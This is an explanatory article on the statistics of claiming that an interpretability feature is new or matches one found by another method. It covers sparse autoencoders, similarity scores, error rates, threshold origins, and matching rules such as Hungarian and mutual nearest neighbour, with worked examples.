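# Statistical standards for claiming that an interpretability feature is new or matches one found by another method

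## What does it mean to say that a feature is new or matches another?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Much of the work consists of breaking the network's internal activity into features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a Polish surname, that researchers can detect in that activity. Several methods find features, and a single run of one method can return millions of them.

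Researchers with a new method want to know whether it has found the same features as older methods or features they missed. The usual evidence is a similarity score. The researchers take one feature, search the other method's output for the feature most similar to it, and report how similar the two are. But a search through thousands of candidates always returns a best one, and its score tends to rise with the number of candidates, even when there is no real match. Researchers therefore need a statistical test to decide how high the best score must be to count as evidence of a match.

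### Activations and the methods that split them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test model, has 768 activations per token in its residual stream. These numbers form a vector, which is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. The residual stream is a running total to which attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) add their outputs. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLPs transform the vector at a single token by passing it through a wide layer of neurons.

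Many methods rest on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation vector extends along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. It also describes a related hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If superposition holds, researchers cannot read the features off the 768 coordinates one by one and need a method that looks for more than 768 directions.

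A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set by rebuilding activations from a few pieces at a time. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the rebuilt activation vector is

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … , with fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Each term belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. The encoder direction eᵢ and the offset cᵢ determine how strongly the latent fires on the input x, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total amount of firing, so most latents stay at zero most of the time. The full set of latents is a dictionary, and their number is its width. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on an average token fewer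 than 300 fired. Width can overstate how many latents are in use. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. The encoder direction of a transcoder latent is therefore in the space of MLP inputs and its decoder direction is in the space of MLP outputs, so anyone comparing it with an SAE latent has to choose between them. Interpretability gives little reason to trust one kind of dictionary over the other. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features to be interpretable.

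Crosscoders cover several layers, or several models, at once. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), each latent has one firing strength for a given input but a separate decoder direction for every layer or model. A latent therefore counts as the same feature across layers if it fires on the same data, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that counted a feature as the same across layers if its direction stayed the same. The two criteria disagree in practice, since most of the crosscoder's latents changed direction substantially from layer to layer, even across layers where they remained strong.

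MLP neurons can also serve as features, without a trained dictionary. The field moved away from them because single neurons often fire on several unrelated things, but newer results support reconsidering them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single computational role or one that overwhelmingly dominates. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or less. A claim that a dictionary feature is new should now probably be tested against neurons as well as other dictionaries.

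Principal component analysis gives a much smaller set of directions, which are mutually perpendicular and ordered by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 of them. Researchers can also find directions for human-labelled concepts, and the size of that set depends on how many concepts people label. For each concept, they collect examples with and without it, fit a simple classifier (a probe) to the activations, and use the probe's weights as the concept's direction. Barez and colleagues point out that such supervised methods often beat SAEs at detecting concepts that have already been named, but cannot discover concepts that nobody has named.

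### Two claims that need different evidence

"This feature matches one found by method B" and "method B did not find this feature" contradict each other, but weak evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. A single convincing pair establishes a match. The claim that method B did not find the feature covers everything the method produced, and a low score for the best candidate is only part of the evidence for it, since the search may have missed a counterpart.

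Splitting is one way this can happen. Barez and colleagues describe a feature in a small SAE that fires on the word "bank" in any sense, and that splits in a wider SAE into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks. Neither latent has to closely resemble the original. A researcher who looks only for the best single match could therefore report the "bank" feature as missing from the wider SAE, even though the two latents together cover the same uses of the word.

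### Four senses of "new"

The word "new" adds a difficulty of its own, because authors use it for at least four different things.

In the narrowest sense, a feature is new if it is absent from one particular trained dictionary of latents. This sense is the easiest to check and the least interesting. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. By this standard, most of the features in one SAE are new relative to another run of the same method.

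People usually want to make a stronger claim, that method B would not learn the feature however often someone ran it. Novelty then depends on the probability that a run of method B learns the feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates, for each SAE feature, the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. It also gives a reason to be cautious about features that do not reappear. Many of them reflect a low-dimensional region of the activation space that SAEs recover every time but divide into different features, so a direction can be missing from a dictionary that covers the surrounding region well.

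In a third sense, a feature is new to the model rather than to the method, because it is absent from an earlier version of the same network. Training a separate dictionary on each version is a poor way to find such features, because separately learned feature spaces can't be compared directly, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) notes of training checkpoints. A crosscoder trained on both versions avoids this problem. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand latents specific to each. Most of these were not immediately interpretable. A few thousand of the shared latents had decoder directions that barely agreed between the two models or even opposed each other, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in those cases the finetuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Whether that counts as a new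 feature is partly a matter of definition. Neurons are easier to compare, because finetuning (further training of a finished model) leaves each neuron in its place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare every neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning, without having to search for a match.

Finally, "new" can mean absent from human labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs work best for discovering unknown concepts. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question at hand. The concept itself may be familiar. A researcher who knows what surprise is might not have known that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it. Other methods may all have a latent for surprise, so a feature that is new in this sense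 isn't necessarily new relative to them.

A feature can easily be new in some of these senses but not in others. For example, one SAE might have no latent for a stock legal phrase, but such a latent might appear when someone retrains the SAE. The model might have had this feature since before finetuning, even though no existing list of labels includes it.

### A running example

Bloom (2024) released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one per layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each SAE has 32 latents for every one of the 768 dimensions (jbloom, *GPT2 Small SAEs*), or 24,576 latents, the figure also listed in Neuronpedia's public catalogue (*0-RES-JB*). Up to a fifth of the latents are dead in the early layers, but practically all of them fire from the seventh layer on, so the width there is also the number of live candidates.

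Suppose another method, A, produces one feature with a direction in the same 768-dimensional space. A researcher compares that direction with the decoder directions of all 24,576 latents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The highest value is 0.35. The feature and its score are invented for this example, but the dictionary is real.

When the closest of a dictionary's 24,576 latents has a cosine of 0.35 with a direction found by method A, the two are about 70 degrees apart. Few people would call them the same direction, which suggests that method A has found something new. But arbitrary directions in so large a space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so 0.35 looks high for a coincidence, and the latent is probably a counterpart that the two methods render differently. That argument is weaker than it looks because 0.35 is the highest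 of 24,576 cosines, and it is not obvious how high the maximum would be if the dictionary held nothing related. The latent could also be a broader or narrower version of what method A found, which would be neither a match nor a new feature. The cosine alone is not enough to choose among these readings.

### The statistical terms

A statistical test makes the choice less subjective. It measures how surprising the data would be if a default assumption were true. The examples below concern tests for a match between a feature and method B's latents.

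| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The default assumption that a test tries to overturn | Nothing in B's dictionary corresponds to this feature. |
| p-value | The probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one | With nothing to find, the same search reaches a best score this high 3 times in 100, so p = 0.03. |
| Type I error | Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true | A researcher matches a surname feature to a latent that has nothing to do with surnames. |
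| Type II error | Failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false | B's dictionary does contain a surname latent, and the test misses it. |
| Power | The probability that a test rejects a null hypothesis that is false | Of 100 features with a real counterpart, a test with 80% power detects about 80. |
| Family-wise error rate | The probability of at least one type I error in a whole set of tests | After tests of 1,000 features at a family-wise rate of 5%, the chance that even one declared match is false is 5%. |
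| False discovery rate | The expected share of type I errors among all rejections | At a rate of 5%, about ten of 200 declared matches are false. |

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no match, so it can't give the probability that a match is real. A p-value of 0.03, for example, does not mean that the match has a 97% chance of being real.

The table includes its last two rows because errors accumulate over many tests. Suppose no latent truly corresponded to the feature. If a researcher tested each of the 24,576 pairs in the running example separately, with a 5% risk of error each time, about 1,229 pairs would still pass as matches.

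The meaning of a type I error depends on what the researcher set out to show. In a test for a match, the null hypothesis is that no correspondence exists, and a type I error is a false match, in which the researcher declares two different features the same. In a test for novelty, the null hypothesis must be that method B did find the feature, and a type I error is false novelty, in which the researcher declares a feature new even though B found it too. Limiting one of these errors to 5% does not limit the other. If a test for a match returns a nonsignificant p-value for the cosine of 0.35, the researcher has failed to show that the two features correspond, but has not shown that method A found something new.

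## How is the similarity of two features scored?

The cosine in the running example depends only on two directions. Other scores compare which inputs make each latent fire, or how the model's output changes when it fires. A pair of latents can score 1 on one of these scores and 0 on another.

The table gives the main scores for a latent j in one dictionary and a latent k in another. As in the SAE formula above, f is a latent's firing strength, e its encoder direction and d its decoder direction. E[…] is an average over inputs, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a latent's firing strength. Δ is the change in the model's output from ablating a latent, which means subtracting its contribution from the activations: Δⱼ(x) = F(x − fⱼ(x)·dⱼ) − F(x), where F is the rest of the network.

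| Score | Formula | Data needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | dⱼ·dₖ / (‖dⱼ‖ ‖dₖ‖) | Weights only | When the latents fire |
| Encoder cosine | eⱼ·eₖ / (‖eⱼ‖ ‖eₖ‖) | Weights only | The offsets, and what the latents write |
| Activation correlation (Pearson) | E[(fⱼ − mⱼ)(fₖ − mₖ)] / (sⱼ sₖ) | Firing strengths on the same inputs | What the latents write |
| Uncentred co-activation | E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²]) | Firing strengths on the same inputs | What the latents write |
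| Jaccard overlap | inputs where both fire / inputs where either fires | Firing sets on the same inputs | Firing strength, and what the latents write |
| F1 overlap | 2 × inputs where both fire / (inputs where j fires + inputs where k fires) | Firing sets on the same inputs | Firing strength, and what the latents write |
| Causal similarity | E[Δⱼ·Δₖ] / √(E‖Δⱼ‖² E‖Δₖ‖²) | A run of the later layers for each ablation | The size of the effects, and how they come about |

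### Scores from the weights

Work on SAEs often uses decoder cosine, partly because it takes little compute. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) give another reason to prefer it to encoder cosine, and they credit the argument to Neel Nanda. Training shapes an encoder direction both to detect a feature and to avoid interference from other features, whereas the decoder direction determines what the latent passes on to later layers. Two latents for the same feature could therefore have different encoder directions only because the other features in their dictionaries differ.

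Encoder cosine gives only partial information about when a latent fires. It leaves out the offset, which sets how much of the direction must be present before the latent fires. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents on each token, firing also depends on how strongly the other latents activate. Paulo and Belrose used encoder and decoder cosine together, and found the two strongly correlated across two SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia 160M.

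The sign of a cosine matters too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value, so two opposite directions count as identical. But an SAE latent only adds positive multiples of its direction, so two latents with a cosine of −1 push the activations in opposite directions. Absolute values make sense for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use them for those in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

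### Scores from firing patterns

Both latents are inactive on most tokens in a typical sample, and keeping or dropping those tokens can greatly change the correlation. Suppose a sample has 10,000 tokens. In pair 1, each latent fires on 100 tokens, always at the same strength, and the two share 80 of those tokens. In pair 2, both latents fire on exactly the same 100 tokens, but their strengths are unrelated and vary with a standard deviation of half the mean.

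| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all tokens | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation without the tokens where both are silent | −0.20 | 0 |
| Uncentred co-activation, either way | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the silent tokens are included, the correlation mostly measures whether the latents fire on the same tokens. Without them, it measures whether the latents' strengths rise and fall together on the tokens where at least one fires. For pair 1, the only remaining variation comes from the 40 tokens where just one latent fires, so the correlation turns negative. Readers therefore need to know which tokens were included to interpret an activation correlation.

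The choice of text has a similar effect. If the sample for pair 1 had only 200 tokens, all from relevant documents, the correlation would be 0.60 instead of 0.80, even with the same 80 shared tokens.

Uncentred co-activation avoids this problem because tokens on which neither latent fires add zero to every sum. But it can score unrelated latents as similar. Two latents that fire independently, each on half of all tokens and at constant strength, have a co-activation of 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of 0. If each fires on 1% of tokens, the co-activation is only 0.01, so this weakness only affects dense latents.

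Jaccard and F1 ignore how strongly a latent fires. Pair 1 has a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80, and pair 2 scores 1 on both. The two scores always rank pairs in the same order, since F1 = 2J/(1 + J), but a threshold set for one can't be applied unchanged to the other. Both are low when one latent is a narrow version of the other. If one latent fires on 1,000 tokens and another on 100 of those tokens, the Jaccard overlap is 0.10, the same as for two equally common latents that share about 18% of their tokens.

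A latent's firing set also depends on how strongly the latent must fire to count. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg say that a latent recovers a feature if some threshold on its firing strength gives a high enough F1. This means searching over thresholds as well as latents, and both searches raise the best score. In their tests against labelled data, they choose the latent and threshold on one set of texts and report the F1 on another, so the searches don't inflate the reported score.

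### Features that live in different spaces

Decoder and encoder cosines require both directions to lie in the same space, with the same coordinates. Two SAEs on the same layer of the same model meet this condition. Dictionaries from different models don't, even if the models have the same number of dimensions, because each model learns its own coordinates. Firing patterns can be compared across models as long as both models process the same inputs.

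Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used activation correlation to pair latents across models such as Pythia-70m (512 dimensions) and Pythia-160m (768 dimensions). They compared only models with the same tokenizer, so that each token in one model had a counterpart in the other. In some pairs, the latents fired most strongly on punctuation, line breaks or the end-of-text token. Lan and colleagues thought these were probably bad pairings, and removing them considerably raised the similarity of the two feature spaces.

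Activations from models with different tokenizers must be aligned before they can be compared. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cuts a text into windows that come out as the same string under every tokenizer, and compares activations at the end of each window. The paper trains one dictionary for four language models and describes how such a design can inflate the score. If latents are selected jointly across the models, they fire together by construction. An earlier method, SPARC, had the highest correlations under joint selection, but SharedSAE's were higher than SPARC's when latents were selected separately for each model.

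Causal similarity can also be measured between features in different spaces, as long as the outputs they affect are comparable. For example, two latents at different layers of one model write to different spaces, but the effects of ablating each can be compared on the model's final output.

### What one score implies about another

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder, co-activation and causal similarity are all cosines, but between different vectors. Decoder cosine uses each latent's direction, co-activation uses a list of its firing strengths on all inputs, and causal similarity uses a list of the changes in the output on all inputs. Pearson correlation is also a cosine, between lists of firing strengths with each list's mean subtracted.

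Decoder cosine and co-activation provably place no constraint on each other. Even if the dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, a pair of features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0, or the reverse.

As a small example of the first result, suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first coordinate measures how strongly a text is about banks, and the second is 5 in financial text and −5 in text about rivers. Latent j has encoder direction (1, 1) and latent k has (1, −1). Both have an offset of −5 and decoder direction (1, 0), and other latents reconstruct the second coordinate.

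| Input | Activations | Latent j fires at | Latent k fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial text 1 | (1, 5) | 1 | 0 |
| Financial text 2 | (2, 5) | 2 | 0 |
| River text 1 | (3, −5) | 0 | 3 |
| River text 2 | (4, −5) | 0 | 4 |

The two latents have a decoder cosine of 1, but their encoder cosine, co-activation and Jaccard overlap are all 0, and their Pearson correlation is −0.89. Their causal similarity is also 0, regardless of the later layers, because on every input at least one of the two latents is inactive, so removing it changes nothing.

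These latents are the two parts of a "bank" feature that has split. Another dictionary might have a single latent that fires at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the same inputs. That latent's co-activation is 0.41 with latent j and 0.91 with latent k, although all three have the same decoder direction. Suvorikova and colleagues show that in a clean split, a part's co-activation with the whole is the square root of its share of the whole's squared firing strength. A feature that splits into four equal parts therefore has a co-activation of only 0.5 with each.

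The example for the reverse case uses two perpendicular directions that are always present together in equal amounts. Latents for the two directions then fire identically, so their co-activation is 1 even though their decoder cosine is 0.

Causal similarity is more closely tied to co-activation. The link runs through the Jacobian J, the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into the resulting change in the output. Using J to approximate the effect of each ablation gives a linearised causal similarity. If J is the same for every input, as it would be if the rest of the network were linear, then

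linearised causal similarity = co-activation × cos(J·dⱼ, J·dₖ).

Since a cosine never exceeds 1, the linearised causal similarity can't exceed the co-activation. In a real network J changes from input to input, and the upper bound becomes a weighted co-activation that gives more weight to inputs where the two directions have a larger effect on the output.

Two latents can score well on causal similarity only if they sometimes fire together, but even latents that always fire together may score badly. For example, the decoder directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, ablating the two latents has opposite effects. Decoder cosine doesn't reflect this difference because it weights all coordinates equally, whether or not the model uses them.

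These cases are constructed, and the two scores may agree more closely in trained dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. That is a good reason to use decoder cosine, which takes less compute, as a first filter, at least in SAEs this small. The result is weaker evidence for pairs with lower cosines, such as the one in the running example.

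### Do features that point the same way do the same thing?

Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into one vector per patch. Li used three settings, each a combination of encoder, layer and dictionary width. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different random seeds and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li then matched each sampled feature to one feature in each of the other four SAEs, using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total decoder cosine similarity, which gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 matched pairs per setting.

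Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output over 500 images that had not been part of the SAEs' training data. The output error is

ε = Σ‖Δ_partner − Δ_feature‖² / Σ‖Δ_feature‖²,

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. This is stricter than causal similarity, because it also counts differences in size. A partner whose ablation has exactly the right effect at half the strength only just passes.

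Li also labelled a match strong if its decoder cosine and its encoder cosine were both above 0.7.

| Setting | Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Strong matches | Strong matches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

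Every pair that passed was a strong match, so a high cosine was necessary for passing in these settings. It was not sufficient, since two in five strong matches at DINOv2 layer 6 failed. Li chose the tolerance of 0.25 before measuring these settings, but relaxing it has little effect on the results. At a tolerance of 0.5, the share of pairs that pass at DINOv2 layer 6 rises only from 12% to 16%.

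Several controls show that passing is not easy. In one, Li kept the trained SAEs but gave each feature the partner of another sampled feature. This control used 128 features per setting, each with a partner in four other SAEs, and repeated the reassignment three times. That makes 1,536 pairs per setting and 4,608 in all, and none of them passed. With their proper partners, the same features passed in 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs in the three settings. (The 512 here is 128 × 4, and only by coincidence equals the number of strong matches at DINOv2 layer 6.)

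Li added this control after seeing the main results and ran it on a new set of 500 images. The 4,608 pairs involve only 384 different features, so they are weaker evidence than 4,608 independent trials. They also show how rarely an arbitrary partner passes, not how rarely the best of thousands of unrelated candidates would. A second control comes closer to measuring the latter. Li matched features to those in SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values, again choosing partners by cosine similarity. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.

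Decoder cosine doesn't measure whether two latents fire on the same inputs. In a further check, Li copied an SAE, kept every decoder direction in place and shuffled the encoder directions and offsets among the latents. Each latent then had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of exactly 1 that fired on different patches. None of the 640 pairs tested this way passed.

The reason strong matches fail is partly arithmetic. Before the later layers come into play, the error between what two latents contribute at their own layer is

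1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ the co-activation and r the ratio of the partner's overall firing strength to the feature's. The best possible r makes this 1 − (cρ)², so the error can be at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 misses that mark even if the two latents fire in perfect proportion. A pair with 0.9 on both scores misses it as well, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

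This error at the layer predicted the result of the output test well. Predicting a pass whenever it was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The prediction took about a hundredth of a second per pair at DINOv2 layer 6, compared with a second for the output test. To check whether the exceptions were real, Li used a third set of images to retest the eight pairs whose errors at the layer and at the output had consistently fallen on opposite sides of 0.25. Only one pair clearly still did, with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, so in that case the later layers had amplified a small difference. These results come from vision encoders, and the failure rate for strong matches in language models could be quite different.

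### Where the 0.7 threshold came from

Many papers count two latents as the same feature if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors is at least 0.7, and most of them cite another paper for that threshold. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes it from Gerasimov and colleagues, who take it from Leask and colleagues. Others follow Paulo and Belrose. Among these, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg apply 0.7 to Pearson correlations as well as cosines, though it may not be equally strict on both scales.

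The choice seems to originate with Bussmann and Leask, who wrote in 2024 that they had "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". They did have some evidence from an experiment in which they added each of the 1,536 latents of one GPT-2 small SAE to an SAE with 768 latents and recorded whether the reconstruction error fell or rose. A fall suggests that the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacks.

| Highest cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
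|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or lower | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

The threshold correctly predicts the direction of the change for 80% of the latents. Almost every latent below 0.7 improved the reconstruction, as predicted, but so did about a third of those above it, which the threshold classes as already present. Bussmann and Leask note that 0.7 is close to 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, above which two vectors are closer to aligned than to perpendicular. This has no particular connection to whether two latents represent the same feature.

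When Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the changeover came at about 0.4, and they used that threshold for those SAEs. The only experiment behind the threshold therefore gives different values for different models. It also tests only whether a latent is redundant in a smaller dictionary, whereas later papers use the threshold mainly to compare SAEs of equal size trained from different seeds.

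Paulo and Belrose offer indirect support for that second use. The cosines of their matched latents form a high cluster and a low cluster, and any threshold between two well-separated clusters gives similar counts. However, Paulo and Belrose do not derive 0.7 from the clusters, and the argument needs to be checked for each new pair of dictionaries.

Li fitted thresholds to a functional outcome instead. In a separate development setting, thresholds of 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine together best predicted the result of the output test. So a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for testing whether two latents are interchangeable, but in Gemma it was too strict for testing whether a latent is redundant. A defensible threshold has to be based on the purpose of the comparison and on data from the dictionaries being compared.

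The best match in the running example scores 0.35, which is below all of these thresholds. Leask and colleagues had a similar case, a latent for the phrase "make sure" whose nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had cosines of around 0.3. They then compared each SAE's reconstruction error on the tokens where the latent fired with its error elsewhere. The error was 0.59 higher on those tokens for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the SAE that contained the latent. This difference is much better evidence than the low cosine that the smaller SAE lacked the feature.

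## How are features paired across two dictionaries?

Scoring every latent in one dictionary against every latent in another gives a similarity matrix. Researchers then need a rule for deciding which pairs match. The choice of rule can change the share of matched features as much as the choice of threshold. Under some rules, a feature counts as missing when the other dictionary merely divides it up differently.

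### The rules on a small matrix

Suppose dictionary A has three latents and dictionary B has four, with these invented cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The simplest rule, best match, pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B and counts the pair as a match if its similarity score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, all three latents in A have a match, although A1 and A2 both match B1.

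Mutual nearest neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. A1 is the best match for both B1 and B2, so A2 and A3 are left unmatched and the only pair kept is A1–B1.

Greedy one-to-one matching pairs the two latents with the highest score in the whole matrix, removes them and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, which leaves A2 paired with B4 at a score of 0.30.

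The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In this example, it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.30, compared with 1.97 for the greedy pairing. It leaves out the most similar pair in the matrix because B1 is the only good match for A2.

Maximum-cardinality matching uses the scores only to decide which pairs reach the threshold, then selects the largest set of those pairs in which no latent appears twice. At a threshold of 0.7, it selects A1–B4, A2–B1 and A3–B2, even though B4 is only A1's third-best candidate. Peng and colleagues use this rule in their work on atomic features, along with a much stricter one called exclusive matching, which accepts a pair only if neither latent reaches the threshold with any other latent.

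| Rule | Matches at 0.6 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match, starting from A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Best match, starting from B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | 1 pair | 1 pair | 1 pair | 1 pair |
| Greedy one-to-one | 2 pairs | 2 pairs | 1 pair | 1 pair |
| Hungarian | 3 pairs | 2 pairs | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Maximum cardinality | 3 pairs | 3 pairs | 2 pairs | 1 pair |
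| Exclusive | 0 pairs | 0 pairs | 0 pairs | 1 pair |

Ties aside, five of these counts always come in the same order, from fewest pairs to most: exclusive matching, mutual nearest neighbour, greedy, maximum cardinality and best match. The Hungarian count can't exceed the maximum-cardinality count, but it can fall below all the others, as it does at a threshold of 0.9, because the algorithm chooses the pairs before the threshold is applied.

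The match rate also depends on which dictionary is the source. At a threshold of 0.7, best match gives 100% starting from A and 75% starting from B. The one-to-one rules give the same two pairs in both directions, but those pairs include 67% of A's features and 50% of B's. The difference is extreme when the widths are very unequal. A one-to-one pairing of 768 principal components with the 24,576 latents in the running example can match at most about 3% of the latents, however good the matches are. A match rate therefore means little without the rule, the threshold, the source and both widths.

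### Splitting and absorption

When the "bank" latent splits into a financial latent and a river latent, the original co-activates much more with the river latent. A one-to-one rule therefore pairs the original with the river latent and leaves the financial latent unmatched, as if it were new.

Switching to decoder cosine only partly helps. All three latents have the same decoder direction, so best-match pairing starting from the split dictionary gives both parts a partner. A one-to-one rule must still leave one part unmatched.

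In absorption, a general latent does not fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires, and the specific latent takes over the general one's contribution. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words starting with L, which may not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

Suvorikova and colleagues model how absorption affects the scores. Suppose dictionary A has separate latents for "starts with L" and "lion", with perpendicular directions. The first fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and the second at strength 1 on the 36 of them that are "lion". In dictionary B, the "starts with L" latent fires only on the other 64 tokens, and a merged latent represents both features on "lion".

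The two general latents then have a co-activation of √0.64 = 0.8. The "lion" latent and the merged latent fire on the same tokens, so their co-activation is 1, but their decoder cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the general feature were slightly stronger on those tokens, the cosine would fall below 0.7 and the "lion" latent would count as missing.

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on a Gemini embedding model. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent activated on between 88% and 100% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still activated on every "ah" word but on only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate latent activated on 87% of the "ab" words. The separate latent's direction was mostly an "ab" direction plus some of the general "a" direction, as the absorption model predicts.

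Both general latents point mainly along the "a" direction, so decoder cosine would probably pair them and hide how much the firing pattern had changed. The new "ab" latent could look like a new feature. At still larger widths, recovery of the general "a" feature improved again. The dip in recovery disappeared when Peng and colleagues let more latents fire at once in the smaller SAEs, so a training setting can make a feature seem to be missing.

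### Matching one feature to a group

One remedy is to compare a feature with several latents together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for concepts that people have labelled in images. Its example is "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit treats each latent as either on or off for each image. It starts with all the images that show the concept and picks the latent whose firings best match them. It then removes the images this latent covers and picks the latent that best fits the rest. The chosen latents form a group, which counts as firing whenever any member fires. The procedure stops when another latent would no longer improve the group's F1 on the full concept, or when the group reaches a size limit,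 which was three in the main experiments.

Suppose a concept appears in 100 images and three latents are available:

| Latent | Images with the concept | Other images | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Q | 50, of which 45 are also in P | 0 | 0.67 |
| R | 35, none of them in P | 5 | 0.50 |

The two best individual latents, P and Q, together cover only 65 of the 100 images and give an F1 of 0.79. Matching pursuit also starts with P, but chooses the next latent based on the 40 images that P misses. R covers 35 of them and Q only five, so it adds R, and the pair has an F1 of 0.95. If R also covers Q's five images, adding Q changes nothing and the procedure stops. The same method would work with the firing set of a latent from another dictionary in place of the labelled concept.

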